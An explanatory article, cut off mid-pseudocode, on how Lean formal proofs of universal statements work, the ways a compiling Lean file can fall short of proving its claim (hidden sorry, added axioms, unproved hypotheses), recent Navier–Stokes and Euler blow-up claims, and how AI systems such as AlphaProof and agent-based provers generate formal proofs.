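# Machine-generated formal proofs of universal statements: from verified lemmas to solved open problems such as Navier–Stokes

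## Universal statements and formal proofs

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written precisely enough for a computer program to check every step. In late 2026 such proofs settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the equations of fluid motion can break down. A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. No one could read a proof that long in a day, so confidence in it rests on the program's check. It therefore matters exactly what the program checked, and how a finite check can settle a claim about infinitely many cases.

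Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but that code written by an AI system needs some tests before people can trust it. Those tests depend on a few ideas from logic that are not very hard and mostly old.

### "For all" and "there exists"

A universal statement is a claim about every object of some kind, such as "every prime number is odd". An existential statement is a claim that at least one object has some property, such as "there is an even prime". Logicians write these statements with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The formula "∀ n, P(n)" means that every n has the property P, and "∃ n, P(n)" means that at least one n has it.

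Denying a statement of one kind gives a statement of the other. "Every prime is odd" is false exactly when some prime is not odd (and 2 isn't). "Some whole number is the largest" is false exactly when every whole number has a larger one. In symbols:

- not (∀ n, P(n)) is the same as ∃ n, not P(n)
- not (∃ n, P(n)) is the same as ∀ n, not P(n)

Negating a statement that begins with several quantifiers changes each ∀ to ∃ and each ∃ to ∀, and negates the condition that follows them. For example, "every n has a larger m" is written ∀ n, ∃ m, m > n, and its negation is ∃ n, ∀ m, m ≤ n.

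A single counterexample refutes a universal statement because it proves the statement's negation, which is existential. Proving a universal statement, or refuting an existential one, requires an argument that covers every case. The two famous results of late 2026 differ in this respect. The Riemann hypothesis is universal (all the nonreal zeros of a certain function lie on one line), whereas OpenAI's result is existential (there is a smooth force that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound in finite time).

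### Why checked cases do not add up to a proof

Checking every member of a finite collection proves a universal statement about it. When the collection is infinite, any finite list of checked cases leaves infinitely many unchecked, and the list is sometimes much weaker evidence than it seems.

The standard cautionary example is the Mertens conjecture. For a positive whole number n, μ(n) is 0 if any prime appears more than once in the prime factorization of n. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. The values for n = 1 to 10 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the conjecture is that they cancel well enough to keep |M(x)| below √x for every x above 1.

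In 1897, Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of values up to 10,000 and on that evidence called the inequality |M(x)| < √x "very probable", as Odlyzko and te Riele recount in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*. Von Sterneck extended the table to selected values up to 5 million and proposed a stronger bound, that |M(x)| stays below half of √x once x is past 200. The stronger bound first fails at n = 7,725,030,629, some 1,500 times beyond the end of von Sterneck's table, where M(n) is 43,947 and half the square root is about 43,946.1.

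Mertens's own version is also false. Odlyzko and te Riele proved this in 1985 without finding a counterexample. Roughly, M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of infinitely many small waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function (the subject of the Riemann hypothesis), and it gets large only where many crests line up. Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits, used an algorithm to search for places where the biggest crests nearly coincide, and showed that a weighted average of M(x)/√x can exceed 1.06. At least one of the averaged values must then exceed 1.06 too. The values of x they found were far too large for anyone to compute M(x) directly.

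Computations have since gone much further, and their results still agree with the conjecture. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, recomputed every value up to $10^{16}$ in about a week and added isolated values much further out. At $10^{25}$ the total is −258,560,632,948, about 8% of the size the conjecture allows. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) notes that all computed values obey the bound. The smallest counterexample may be enormous. The best upper limit on it in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) is about $e^{1.96 \times 10^{19}}$, a number with more than eight quintillion digits.

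By the time of the disproof, most experts already doubted the conjecture despite the supporting table. It implied unexpected arithmetical relations among the zeros of the zeta function, and nobody could see why such relations should hold.

A second example comes from the Riemann hypothesis itself, which has a form that uses nothing beyond school arithmetic and logarithms. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and $H_n$ for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if

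$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n \quad \text{for all } n \ge 1.$$

Take n = 12. Its divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and they add up to 28, the example that Baez (2019), in *The Riemann Hypothesis Says 5040 is the Last*, also uses. On the other side, $H_{12}$ is about 3.103, $e^{H_{12}}$ is about 22.27 and $\ln H_{12}$ is about 1.132, so the right-hand side comes to about 28.32. The inequality holds, with about a third of a unit to spare. (For 13, which is prime, σ is only 14 and the right-hand side is about 31, so there is no contest.)

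The inequality comes closest to failing at numbers with unusually many small divisors. Lagarias points out that if it failed at all, it would fail at one of the colossally abundant numbers, such as 2, 6, 12, 60, 120, 360, 2520 and 5040. A search for a counterexample could therefore skip nearly all numbers, but it could never check every colossally abundant number because there are infinitely many. Lagarias also warns that any counterexample would have to be very large. Checking the inequality at 12, or at the first million colossally abundant numbers, does not prove the universal statement.

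Finite checking can be a legitimate part of a proof when a general argument covers all the other cases. To show that the Riemann hypothesis implies the inequality, Lagarias used a theorem of Guy Robin for every n from 5,041 upward and a computer check for the numbers from 1 to 5,040. Since the Riemann hypothesis has now been proved, the inequality holds for every n.

### How Lean represents a proof

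*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes formal proof as exhaustive checking down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking by hand is possible in principle but takes far too many steps in practice, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs in the software, which checks that the proofs are valid. Most of the work discussed here uses Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians.

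Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects each finished proof. Lean's many other tools for writing proofs can be sophisticated or unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A kernel can also have errors, which is one reason people have written several independent ones. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. According to a Lean presentation from June 2026, it contains more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors, and a new proof can use any of them.

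Until recently, writing all this out took so much work that formal proof remained a specialty. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* compares that figure with the 17 hours OpenAI's system took to formalise and check its fluid proof.

A kernel can check a claim about all whole numbers with a finite amount of work because Lean treats the proof as a function. Every statement in Lean is a type in the programmer's sense, meaning a kind of value, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "∀ n, P(n)" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n). Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives one rule for building such a function and one for using it. To build it, one proves P(x) for an arbitrary x, assuming nothing about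 x except its type. To use it, one applies it to a particular value t, which gives a proof of P(t).

The kernel checks the body of the function once, with n left arbitrary, instead of running it on each number in turn. A body that is correct for an arbitrary n is correct for every n. The lecture notes *Quantifiers* stress that the function has to be total, meaning it must return a proof for every input. Lean does not accept a function that works for even n but gets stuck on odd n, because it would prove nothing about odd n. A proof of "if p then q" is likewise a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

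A proof of "∃ n, P(n)" is more concrete because it consists of a particular object, the witness, and a proof that the witness has property P. To prove that some natural number is greater than 0, Lean's textbook supplies the number 1 and a proof that 1 > 0. To prove that some n equals 4 + 5, a user supplies 9 and Lean checks the addition.

The Mertens disproof gave no explicit counterexample, but it could still be formalised under this scheme. Someone formalising it could assume that every x obeys the bound, derive a contradiction, and conclude by classical logic that some x does not. Lean allows this, but the proof then relies on a form of the axiom of choice.

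### An induction, line by line

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². Kansas State University's *Algebra example* checks this for n = 3 and n = 7, where the sums are 9 and 49, and then proves it for every n by induction. The proof shows that the claim holds for the first value of n, and that whenever it holds for one value it holds for the next.

Here is that proof in Lean, with small changes of naming from *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals Equals n²* (2026), a two-page note that an AI pipeline wrote:

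```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ m hm =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, hm]
    ring
```

`import Mathlib` makes the library available.

`theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :` names the theorem and introduces n as an arbitrary natural number, so the theorem applies to all n even though no ∀ appears. The statement follows the colon. `Finset.range n` contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so the sum is 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), and the claim is that it equals n². `:= by` ends the statement and starts the proof, which is a series of instructions called tactics. Each tactic works on the current goal, which is what still has to be proved.

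`induction n with` replaces the single goal by two: the case n = 0, and the step from m to m + 1.

`| zero => simp` handles n = 0. The sum has no terms, so it is 0, and 0² is also 0. The tactic `simp` proves the two sides equal by simplifying them.

`| succ m hm =>` begins the induction step. Here m is an arbitrary natural number, and `hm` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the first m odd numbers add up to m². The goal is to prove the same claim for m + 1.

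`rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, hm]` rewrites the goal twice. `Finset.sum_range_succ` is a Mathlib theorem that splits the last term off a sum, so the left side becomes the sum of the first m odd numbers, plus (2m + 1). Then `hm` replaces that sum with m². The remaining goal is m² + (2m + 1) = (m + 1)².

`ring` finishes the job. It proves identities that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra, and this is one.

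Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel. The proof is a function in the sense above. Given 7, it returns a proof that the first 7 odd numbers add up to 49. You can picture this proof as the case 0 followed by seven applications of the step. The only specific case written in the code is 0.

### Lemmas, axioms and `sorry`

A theorem is a statement with a proof. A lemma is a theorem proved for use in a larger proof, and the kernel checks both in the same way. In the example, `Finset.sum_range_succ` is used as a lemma.

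Lean also has a placeholder, the word `sorry`, which a writer can put where a proof should go. It closes any goal, true or false, and Lean only gives a warning. This is useful for planning a long proof, because one can state all the pieces first and prove them later. It also means that a file can contain a precise theorem statement with no proof. For example, Morrison's *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH* poses the equivalence as a Lean problem, with the statement complete and `sorry` for the proof. The entry still had no solution in May 2026. Mathematicians have had an ordinary proof since 2001, so the `sorry` there marks a proof that hasn't been written in Lean, but in a new result it could mark a step that nobody knows how to prove.

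An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's introduction to Lean, declares an axiom that 2 = 3 and then uses it to prove 2 + 2 = 6. The two-line proof replaces each 2 with a 3 and then checks that 3 + 3 = 6. Lean raises no error, because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Worse, the axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

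So a reader of a Lean theorem needs to know which axioms it depends on, including through its lemmas. The command `#print axioms theorem_name` lists them. `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are routine, because they belong to Lean's standard foundations. `sorryAx` means that the theorem depends on a `sorry`, possibly in a lemma in another file. In July 2025 the command listed `sorryAx` for Fermat's Last Theorem in Buzzard's Lean project, which was still formalising the proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof in September 2026 by formalising an older version of the argument than the one Buzzard's project had been following.

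## What a verified lemma leaves unproved

To get a theorem T from a verified lemma L, someone must also prove that L implies T, and all the difficulty may be in that step.

Suppose T is the claim that n² < 2ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5, and L is the case n = 5, which is 25 < 32. Lean can check L in a moment, but proving "L implies T" is then exactly as hard as proving T. Combining a proof of the implication with the proof of L gives a proof of T, and any proof of T also proves the implication without using L. The same holds for every lemma that already has a proof. A good lemma may still make the proof of T much easier to find, but checking the lemma doesn't show whether it will.

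Verifying many individual cases doesn't prove T either. A program can write out a thousand verified lemmas, one for each case from n = 5 to n = 1,004, in seconds. Proving T requires a lemma that connects each case to the next. If n² < 2ⁿ, then doubling gives 2n² < 2ⁿ⁺¹, and 2n² is at least (n + 1)² once n ≥ 3, so the inequality also holds for n + 1. This lemma and the case n = 5 prove T by induction, so the other 999 cases are unnecessary.

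### Seven ways to fall short

The table uses the same small theorem to show seven ways a Lean file can compile without proving the intended statement.

| Shortfall | What the file contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many cases | A proof for n = 5 to 1,000,000 | Every larger n |
| A special case | A proof for every even n ≥ 5 | The odd numbers |
| A weaker bound | A proof that n < 2ⁿ for every n | The step from n to n² |
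| A related problem | A proof that n² < 3ⁿ for every n | The smaller right-hand side, 2ⁿ |
| An unproved step | The case n = 5, with `sorry` for the induction step | A proof of the step |
| An added axiom | An axiom that asserts the induction step | A proof of the axiom |
| A conditional theorem | "If the induction step holds, the inequality holds for every n ≥ 5" | A proof of the "if" part |

As the Mertens conjecture shows, checking finitely many cases can be badly misleading. Proving a special case is still often a real achievement. Tarek Elgindi, for example, found a singular solution of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. But Charles Fefferman told Communications of the ACM that the solution "isn't quite as smooth as one would like", so it doesn't settle the famous question, which is about fluids that start perfectly smooth.

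Weaker bounds can be hard to spot because they often look like the real thing. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens (2026), in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4*, describe a mistake of this kind in a library that they built with language models. A typical estimate in their subject bounds the size of a solution u by a constant C times the size of the data f. In simplified form, they wanted the first of these statements and had the second:

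- ∃ C, ∀ u, f: size(u) ≤ C · size(f)
- ∀ u, f, ∃ C: size(u) ≤ C · size(f)

The first requires one constant that works for every solution, while the second allows a different constant, of any size, for each solution, so the inequality constrains almost nothing. Lean accepted the proofs and listed only its three standard axioms. The error affected every estimate in one part of the library, and a human review caught it before the pair wrote their paper.

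Thomas Hou and colleagues studied a family of equations in which a number ε sets the strength of convection, the fluid's transport of its own motion. There is no convection at ε = 0, and ε = 1 gives the true Euler equations. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, 2026) reports that the simulations by Hou's group showed a travelling singularity at values of ε up to 0.3 but not at 0.4. Even a complete proof at ε = 0.3 would have left the question open for the Euler equations themselves.

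The last three rows of the table are specific to formal proof. A `sorry` in another file is easy to miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`.

The command `#print axioms` reveals a hidden `sorry` and any added axioms, but someone must then judge whether those axioms are acceptable. An axiom that asserts the step nobody can prove is no better than a `sorry`. Jason Rute, a regular on the Lean community's chat forum, thinks an axiom can be defensible when it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), he also warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

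### The missing step as a hypothesis

Conditional theorems are the hardest of the seven to notice, because neither compiling the file nor listing its axioms gives any warning. Here is a complete example:

```
opaque Flow : Type
opaque SmoothAt : Flow → Nat → Prop

def KeyEstimate : Prop :=
  ∀ (u : Flow) (t : Nat), SmoothAt u t → SmoothAt u (t + 1)

def GlobalRegularity : Prop :=
  ∀ (u : Flow), SmoothAt u 0 → ∀ (t : Nat), SmoothAt u t

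theorem main (h : KeyEstimate) : GlobalRegularity := by
  intro u h0 t
  induction t with
  | zero => exact h0
  | succ m hm => exact h u m hm

#print axioms main
```

The word `opaque` introduces a name and hides everything about it except its type. `Flow` stands for the possible motions of a fluid, and `SmoothAt u t` for the claim that the motion u is smooth after t seconds. (Time moves in whole seconds here to keep the example short.) `KeyEstimate` is the claim that a flow smooth at one second is still smooth at the next. `GlobalRegularity` is the claim that a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever. The two `def` lines only state these claims. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it.

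The proof of `main` is an easy induction. The flow is smooth at the start by assumption, and `h` extends smoothness from each second to the next. The file compiles, and the output of the last line shows that `main` does not depend on any axioms. `sorryAx` does not appear because the proof of the implication is complete. A similar theorem about real fluids would use Mathlib's analysis, so its axiom list would show the usual three axioms.

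The unproved part is in the statement, inside the brackets: `(h : KeyEstimate)`. Given a proof of `KeyEstimate`, `main` would return a proof of `GlobalRegularity`, but nobody has given it one. The work would be finished only when someone could write

```
theorem keyEstimate : KeyEstimate := ...
theorem finished : GlobalRegularity := main keyEstimate
```

with a real proof in place of the dots. All the fluid mechanics would have to go there.

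A hypothesis can be as strong as the conclusion. If `KeyEstimate` were defined as `GlobalRegularity`, the proof of `main` would be just the hypothesis `h`. Hypotheses can also be impossible to satisfy. A 2026 university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives a theorem `primes_are_odd`, which concludes that p is odd from the hypotheses that p is prime and that p = 4. Lean accepts it because no prime equals 4, so the theorem has no counterexample.

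In a large project the hypothesis may be much harder to see. The lecture's main example is a Lean formalisation of a paper showing that one operation, exp x − log y, can generate every function on a scientific calculator. The project has no `sorry` and no unusual axioms, but some secondary results depend on a type class (roughly, a hypothesis that Lean tries to fill in automatically) called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, and the project never supplies what it requires. The project labels these results as conditional, but its axiom list does not show the condition. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens found a similar gap in another Lean library, where some theorems about integrals over a boundary assume that two ways of computing the integral agree.

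Conditional theorems are still respectable. Number theorists spent decades proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then T". Each result proved only the implication until November 2026, when it gave an unconditional theorem.

### Budden's Navier–Stokes claim

At the end of 2025, David Budden, once associated in some way with Google DeepMind, claimed on X that he had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and would publish a Lean proof. He had also bet $10,000 that he would upload a solution to the preprint server arXiv during 2025. To win, he needed the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, to recognise the paper as a solution.

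In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked on the Lean community's forum on January 2 where people were discussing the proof. Eric Wieser replied that there was little to discuss on the forum because the promised Lean file had not appeared.

Rute then reviewed two files and at least one screenshot that Budden had released, along with another file that he had sent privately to Elliot Glazer. The early files contained circular arguments, relied on many axioms and assumptions, and did not compile. After Glazer coached him, Budden produced one file that Lean accepted. By Rute's account, it was far from a complete proof and probably also used a measure of function size that Budden had not intended. The last release was a screenshot of errors that he was still trying to fix. Rute concluded that Budden "never had anything remotely resembling a working Lean proof".

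Kevin Buzzard had lost interest on the first day, when the code Budden offered as evidence didn't compile. Budden complained that his struggle was with Mathlib. Another forum member, Mirek Olšák, agreed that Lean is inconvenient for differential equations, but expected that any system smart enough to solve a Millennium problem could cope with that.

The discussion also uncovered two faults in the formal statement to be proved. Budden had said he was using a Lean statement of the problem from the LeanDojo project's public collection. Tomas Skrivan noticed that the statement's definition of a solution lasting forever required a real number to equal infinity, which is impossible. The definition of breakdown was also faulty, because it required that no solution last longer than a given one but let the region of space where the equations had to hold vary. One could choose the empty region, where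 there is nothing to check, and make a "solution" last as long as one liked.

Olšák proved in a few lines that neither existence nor breakdown can hold under these definitions, and jokingly posted a full "solution" of the Navier–Stokes problem. Skrivan wrote new versions of the four official statements and submitted them to a Google DeepMind collection of open problems in Lean.

Lean users could reject the claim quickly once they had files to inspect. Rute was more worried about lesser theorems, which would attract fewer critical readers. We can learn little from this episode about how good AI is at mathematics, because there was never a proof to assess.

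### A candidate for Euler blow-up

Ganeshram and colleagues have a much stronger case, and they say clearly what remains to be done. Their September 2026 work concerns the Euler equations in unbounded space with no outside force. They looked for a blow-up that is self-similar, meaning that the flow keeps the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. For the rate u at which the fluid turns about a central axis, the assumed form is

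$$u(r,z,t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\; U\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{T-t}},\ \frac{z-z_c(t)}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right).$$

Here r is the distance from the axis, z is the position along it, T is the time of the blow-up, and $z_c(t)$ is the moving centre of the pattern. U is the pattern's fixed shape, or profile. When the remaining time T − t falls by a factor of 100, the pattern becomes 10 times smaller and turns 100 times faster. Substituting this form (and similar ones for two related quantities) into the Euler equations removes time from them, so the task is to find a profile that satisfies the resulting equations.

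The team trained neural networks to minimise the error in those equations. Better training methods reduced the mean squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to about $10^{-10}$. They then replaced the networks with piecewise polynomials, which are easier to analyse, and bounded the remaining error using interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error. The remaining error is of order $10^{-5}$ in an average sense and $10^{-3}$ at worst.

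That is only an approximate solution. Earlier simulations of fluids also seemed to blow up, but according to Communications of the ACM, some of those apparent singularities disappeared when Hou and others computed more precisely. A proof has to show that a true solution stays close to the approximate profile up to time T.

A companion paper sets out how such a proof would go. Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, measure how far a solution is from the profile after rescaling, and prove that a solution that starts within a distance δ stays within it if several estimates hold, including

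$$\Lambda_3\,\delta + \frac{\Lambda_R}{\delta} < \Lambda_{\text{stab}}.$$

$\Lambda_{\text{stab}}$ measures damping, the tendency of small disturbances to die away. $\Lambda_R$ comes from the error in the approximate profile, and $\Lambda_3$ from disturbances interacting with one another. The inequality therefore requires the damping to outweigh both the error and the interactions.

The left side is smallest when $\delta = \sqrt{\Lambda_R/\Lambda_3}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\Lambda_3\Lambda_R}$. If the method allows that $\delta$, making $\Lambda_R$ 100 times smaller makes the left side only 10 times smaller. If $\Lambda_{\text{stab}}$ is zero or negative, greater accuracy will not help.

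Nobody had rigorously established the necessary constants when the papers came out. The result is therefore conditional, like `main` above. If the estimates hold, the Euler equations blow up. Duruisseaux and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the profile may not be stable.

Some evidence supports it. The numerical work found damping in most of the region, and the team has specific remedies for the two difficult spots. But Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that many mathematicians expect any singularities in more realistic fluid equations to be unstable, so that the slightest change to the starting conditions would prevent them.

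The Lean part of the project checks algebraic identities and derivations used in the argument. These checks are useful in such a long calculation, but they cannot show that the damping is large enough. Ganeshram and colleagues describe the remaining work as primarily computational. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but thought that a rigorous proof of stability might still take enormous theoretical effort as well as computation. His caution seems right, since according to the companion paper, some estimates may need further mathematical work.

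Whether solutions of the unforced Euler equations can blow up at all no longer depends on this candidate. Ganeshram and colleagues note that a construction produced almost entirely by language models appeared around the same time.

### When lemmas do add up

Most large formal proofs are built from lemmas, and people often plan them as a graph. Each node is a statement, and an arrow from one node to another means that the proof of the second uses the first. Suppose T depends on A and B, and B depends on C. A team can state all four in Lean with `sorry` for each proof, then work on them in any order. Someone may prove T from A and B first, but `#print axioms` will still list `sorryAx` for T until A, B and C also have proofs. Once all four have proofs, T is a theorem, provided that no unproved hypothesis remains in its statement.

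A well-known example is the formal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in 2023. The conjecture concerns sets of strings of n binary digits, where one adds two strings digit by digit and 1 + 1 = 0. Let A be such a set, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two of its members. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, the theorem says that at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup H, itself no larger than A, cover the whole of A. (A subgroup here is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members.)

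Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao had written an ordinary proof. Within days of its release, Tao began formalising it with Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta, and they finished in about three weeks, according to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. They coordinated the work with Blueprint, Patrick Massot's tool for drawing lemma graphs.

In a project like that, the number of finished lemmas is a reasonable guide to progress. Mathematicians already had a written argument, so they had good reason to think that every node was provable and that together the nodes would give the theorem. With an open problem, they have no such assurance. A person, or an AI prover that splits a goal into subgoals, can draw a graph in which 99 nodes are routine and the last is as hard as the original problem.

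The library of Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens contains a smaller example of a conditional theorem becoming unconditional. One theorem establishes that the Poisson equation, a standard equation of physics, has exactly one solution of a certain kind in any region where a particular inequality holds. Another establishes that the inequality holds in every bounded region, so together they give the result for bounded regions without having to assume the inequality.

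They also label each step of a proof as discharged, warranted by a citation, routine, or open, which other projects could copy. A step is discharged when Lean has checked it and a person has compared the formal statement with the written one. All the results they claim are discharged. A project with 99% of its steps discharged could still lack a proof of its main theorem if the hard step is open.

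*NAVIER–STOKES EXISTENCE AN SMOOTHNESS* (2026), a document posted online in February, claims a complete proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth, and divides it into numbered "nodes" with explicit dependencies. This graph format may help a reader look for gaps, but it is not evidence of a proof, because an argument can have it even if some of its nodes are false.

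## How machines produce formal proofs

A program that writes formal proofs can be useful even if most of its attempts fail, because Lean automatically rejects bad proofs and its error messages help locate the mistake. Older systems relied on models that companies trained specially to write formal proofs. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems of 2026 are typically agents built on general-purpose language models. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a text editor and the Lean compiler.

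### Searching one step at a time

The older approach builds a proof one tactic at a time. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how its search works:

1. Lean displays the current goal and hypotheses as text.
2. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the text, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
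3. Lean tries the tactics. Each one that works leads to a new goal, which becomes a new branch of a tree.
4. The search picks a promising branch and repeats the process until no goals remain.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. To prove "P and Q", for example, one must prove both P and Q. AlphaProof scores a split by the part with the longest proof, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. Two parts that need 5 steps each score better than parts that need 1 and 9, although both total 10. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that the search turns first to the part that looks hardest, which is sensible because proving the easy part is no use if the hard part is impossible.

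The proofs can be very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that

$$(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

for all real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. The AlphaProof solution that Hubert and colleagues print has two tactics. The first applies an inequality from Mathlib, which shows that $a^a b^b c^c d^d$ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for proofs of polynomial inequalities, with a few cubes such as (a − b)³ as hints.

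### Learning from Lean's verdict

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples, each pairing a goal in Mathlib with the tactic a human author used on it. Most of its ability came from a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. AlphaProof attempted problems, Lean checked the attempts, and training made AlphaProof more likely to use the tactics that had led to verified proofs.

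This required far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore trained a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements and Lean could still check its answers. Since many of the statements were false, AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove them. It started with a small search on each problem and searched 17% longer after each failure, up to a limit. The stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips).

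For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the target. A language model generated a large number of related problems, including simpler and more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on those in the same way before it returned to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three problems, each after two to three days of such practice. (People had translated the problems into Lean.)

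On a test set of university competition problems, ordinary search solved 39.4% using 12 TPU-hours per problem. Training on variants raised this to 56.1% but used 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computing.

By 2026 this kind of search was no longer enough by itself. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof's tree search alone on nine Erdős problems that a newer agent had solved. The search solved none of them. Some newer agents can still call AlphaProof as a tool.

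### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

A language model can also write a complete proof at once. Lean compiles the proof, and if there are errors, the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. Hubert and colleagues credit the Baldur system with pioneering whole-proof generation. Later models, such as Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover, mixed explanations in ordinary language with the Lean code, which let them plan before writing.

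Many repairs have little to do with mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the project described below, includes a file that failed with the error "Ambiguous term" because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a family of groups and a function on the complex numbers. The model identified the conflict and chose to write the full name.

At first it was not obvious that writing longer pieces of proof would beat searching step by step. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes a common belief that breaking proofs into single steps helps a model learn from less data, but it reports no known systematic comparison. Language models then improved quickly. Writing and repairing longer pieces is now the usual method, and tree search is optional.

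### Splitting a goal and keeping the pieces

Long proofs usually need an outline, which in Lean can be a proof whose intermediate claims still end in `sorry`.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used such outlines to make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it released in 2025. A large general model wrote an informal plan and stated its steps as subgoals in Lean, and a smaller model tried to prove each one. When the smaller model had proved them all, DeepSeek joined the results into a complete proof and combined it with the plan as a training example. DeepSeek then trained the prover further with reinforcement learning.

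ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, wrote lemmas as separate statements ahead of the main theorem. The lemmas that Lean accepted went into a pool that later attempts could use, even if the attempt that produced them failed to prove the theorem. Seed-Prover's successor, version 1.5, was closer to an agent. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), ByteDance trained the model itself to call tools.

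*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform to which anyone with an AI agent can contribute. Each theorem has its own file, separate from its proofs, and nobody can change its statement after publication. A proof may import open theorems, in which case it counts as a sketch. Other agents can then work on each of those theorems without compiling the rest of the project.

One of their examples is Huang's theorem, formerly the sensitivity conjecture. Take an n-dimensional cube, which has 2ⁿ corners, and choose any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half. The theorem says that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. The sketch derives it mainly from three lemmas:

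- A certain 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix, which records the edges of the cube using 1 and −1, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- If one keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n. This follows from Cauchy's interlacing theorem.
- The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any corner has.

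Lean accepts a sketch even if one of its lemmas is false. During this project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent then added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### An agent that alternates between a model and Lean

AlphaProof Nexus, the system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, shows how simple a current agent can be. Its basic version works roughly like this:

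```
sketch = target theorem, with sorry as its proof
while budget remains:
    for each turn in the episode:
        sketch = model edits sketch, given Lean's last message
        message = Lean compiles sketch
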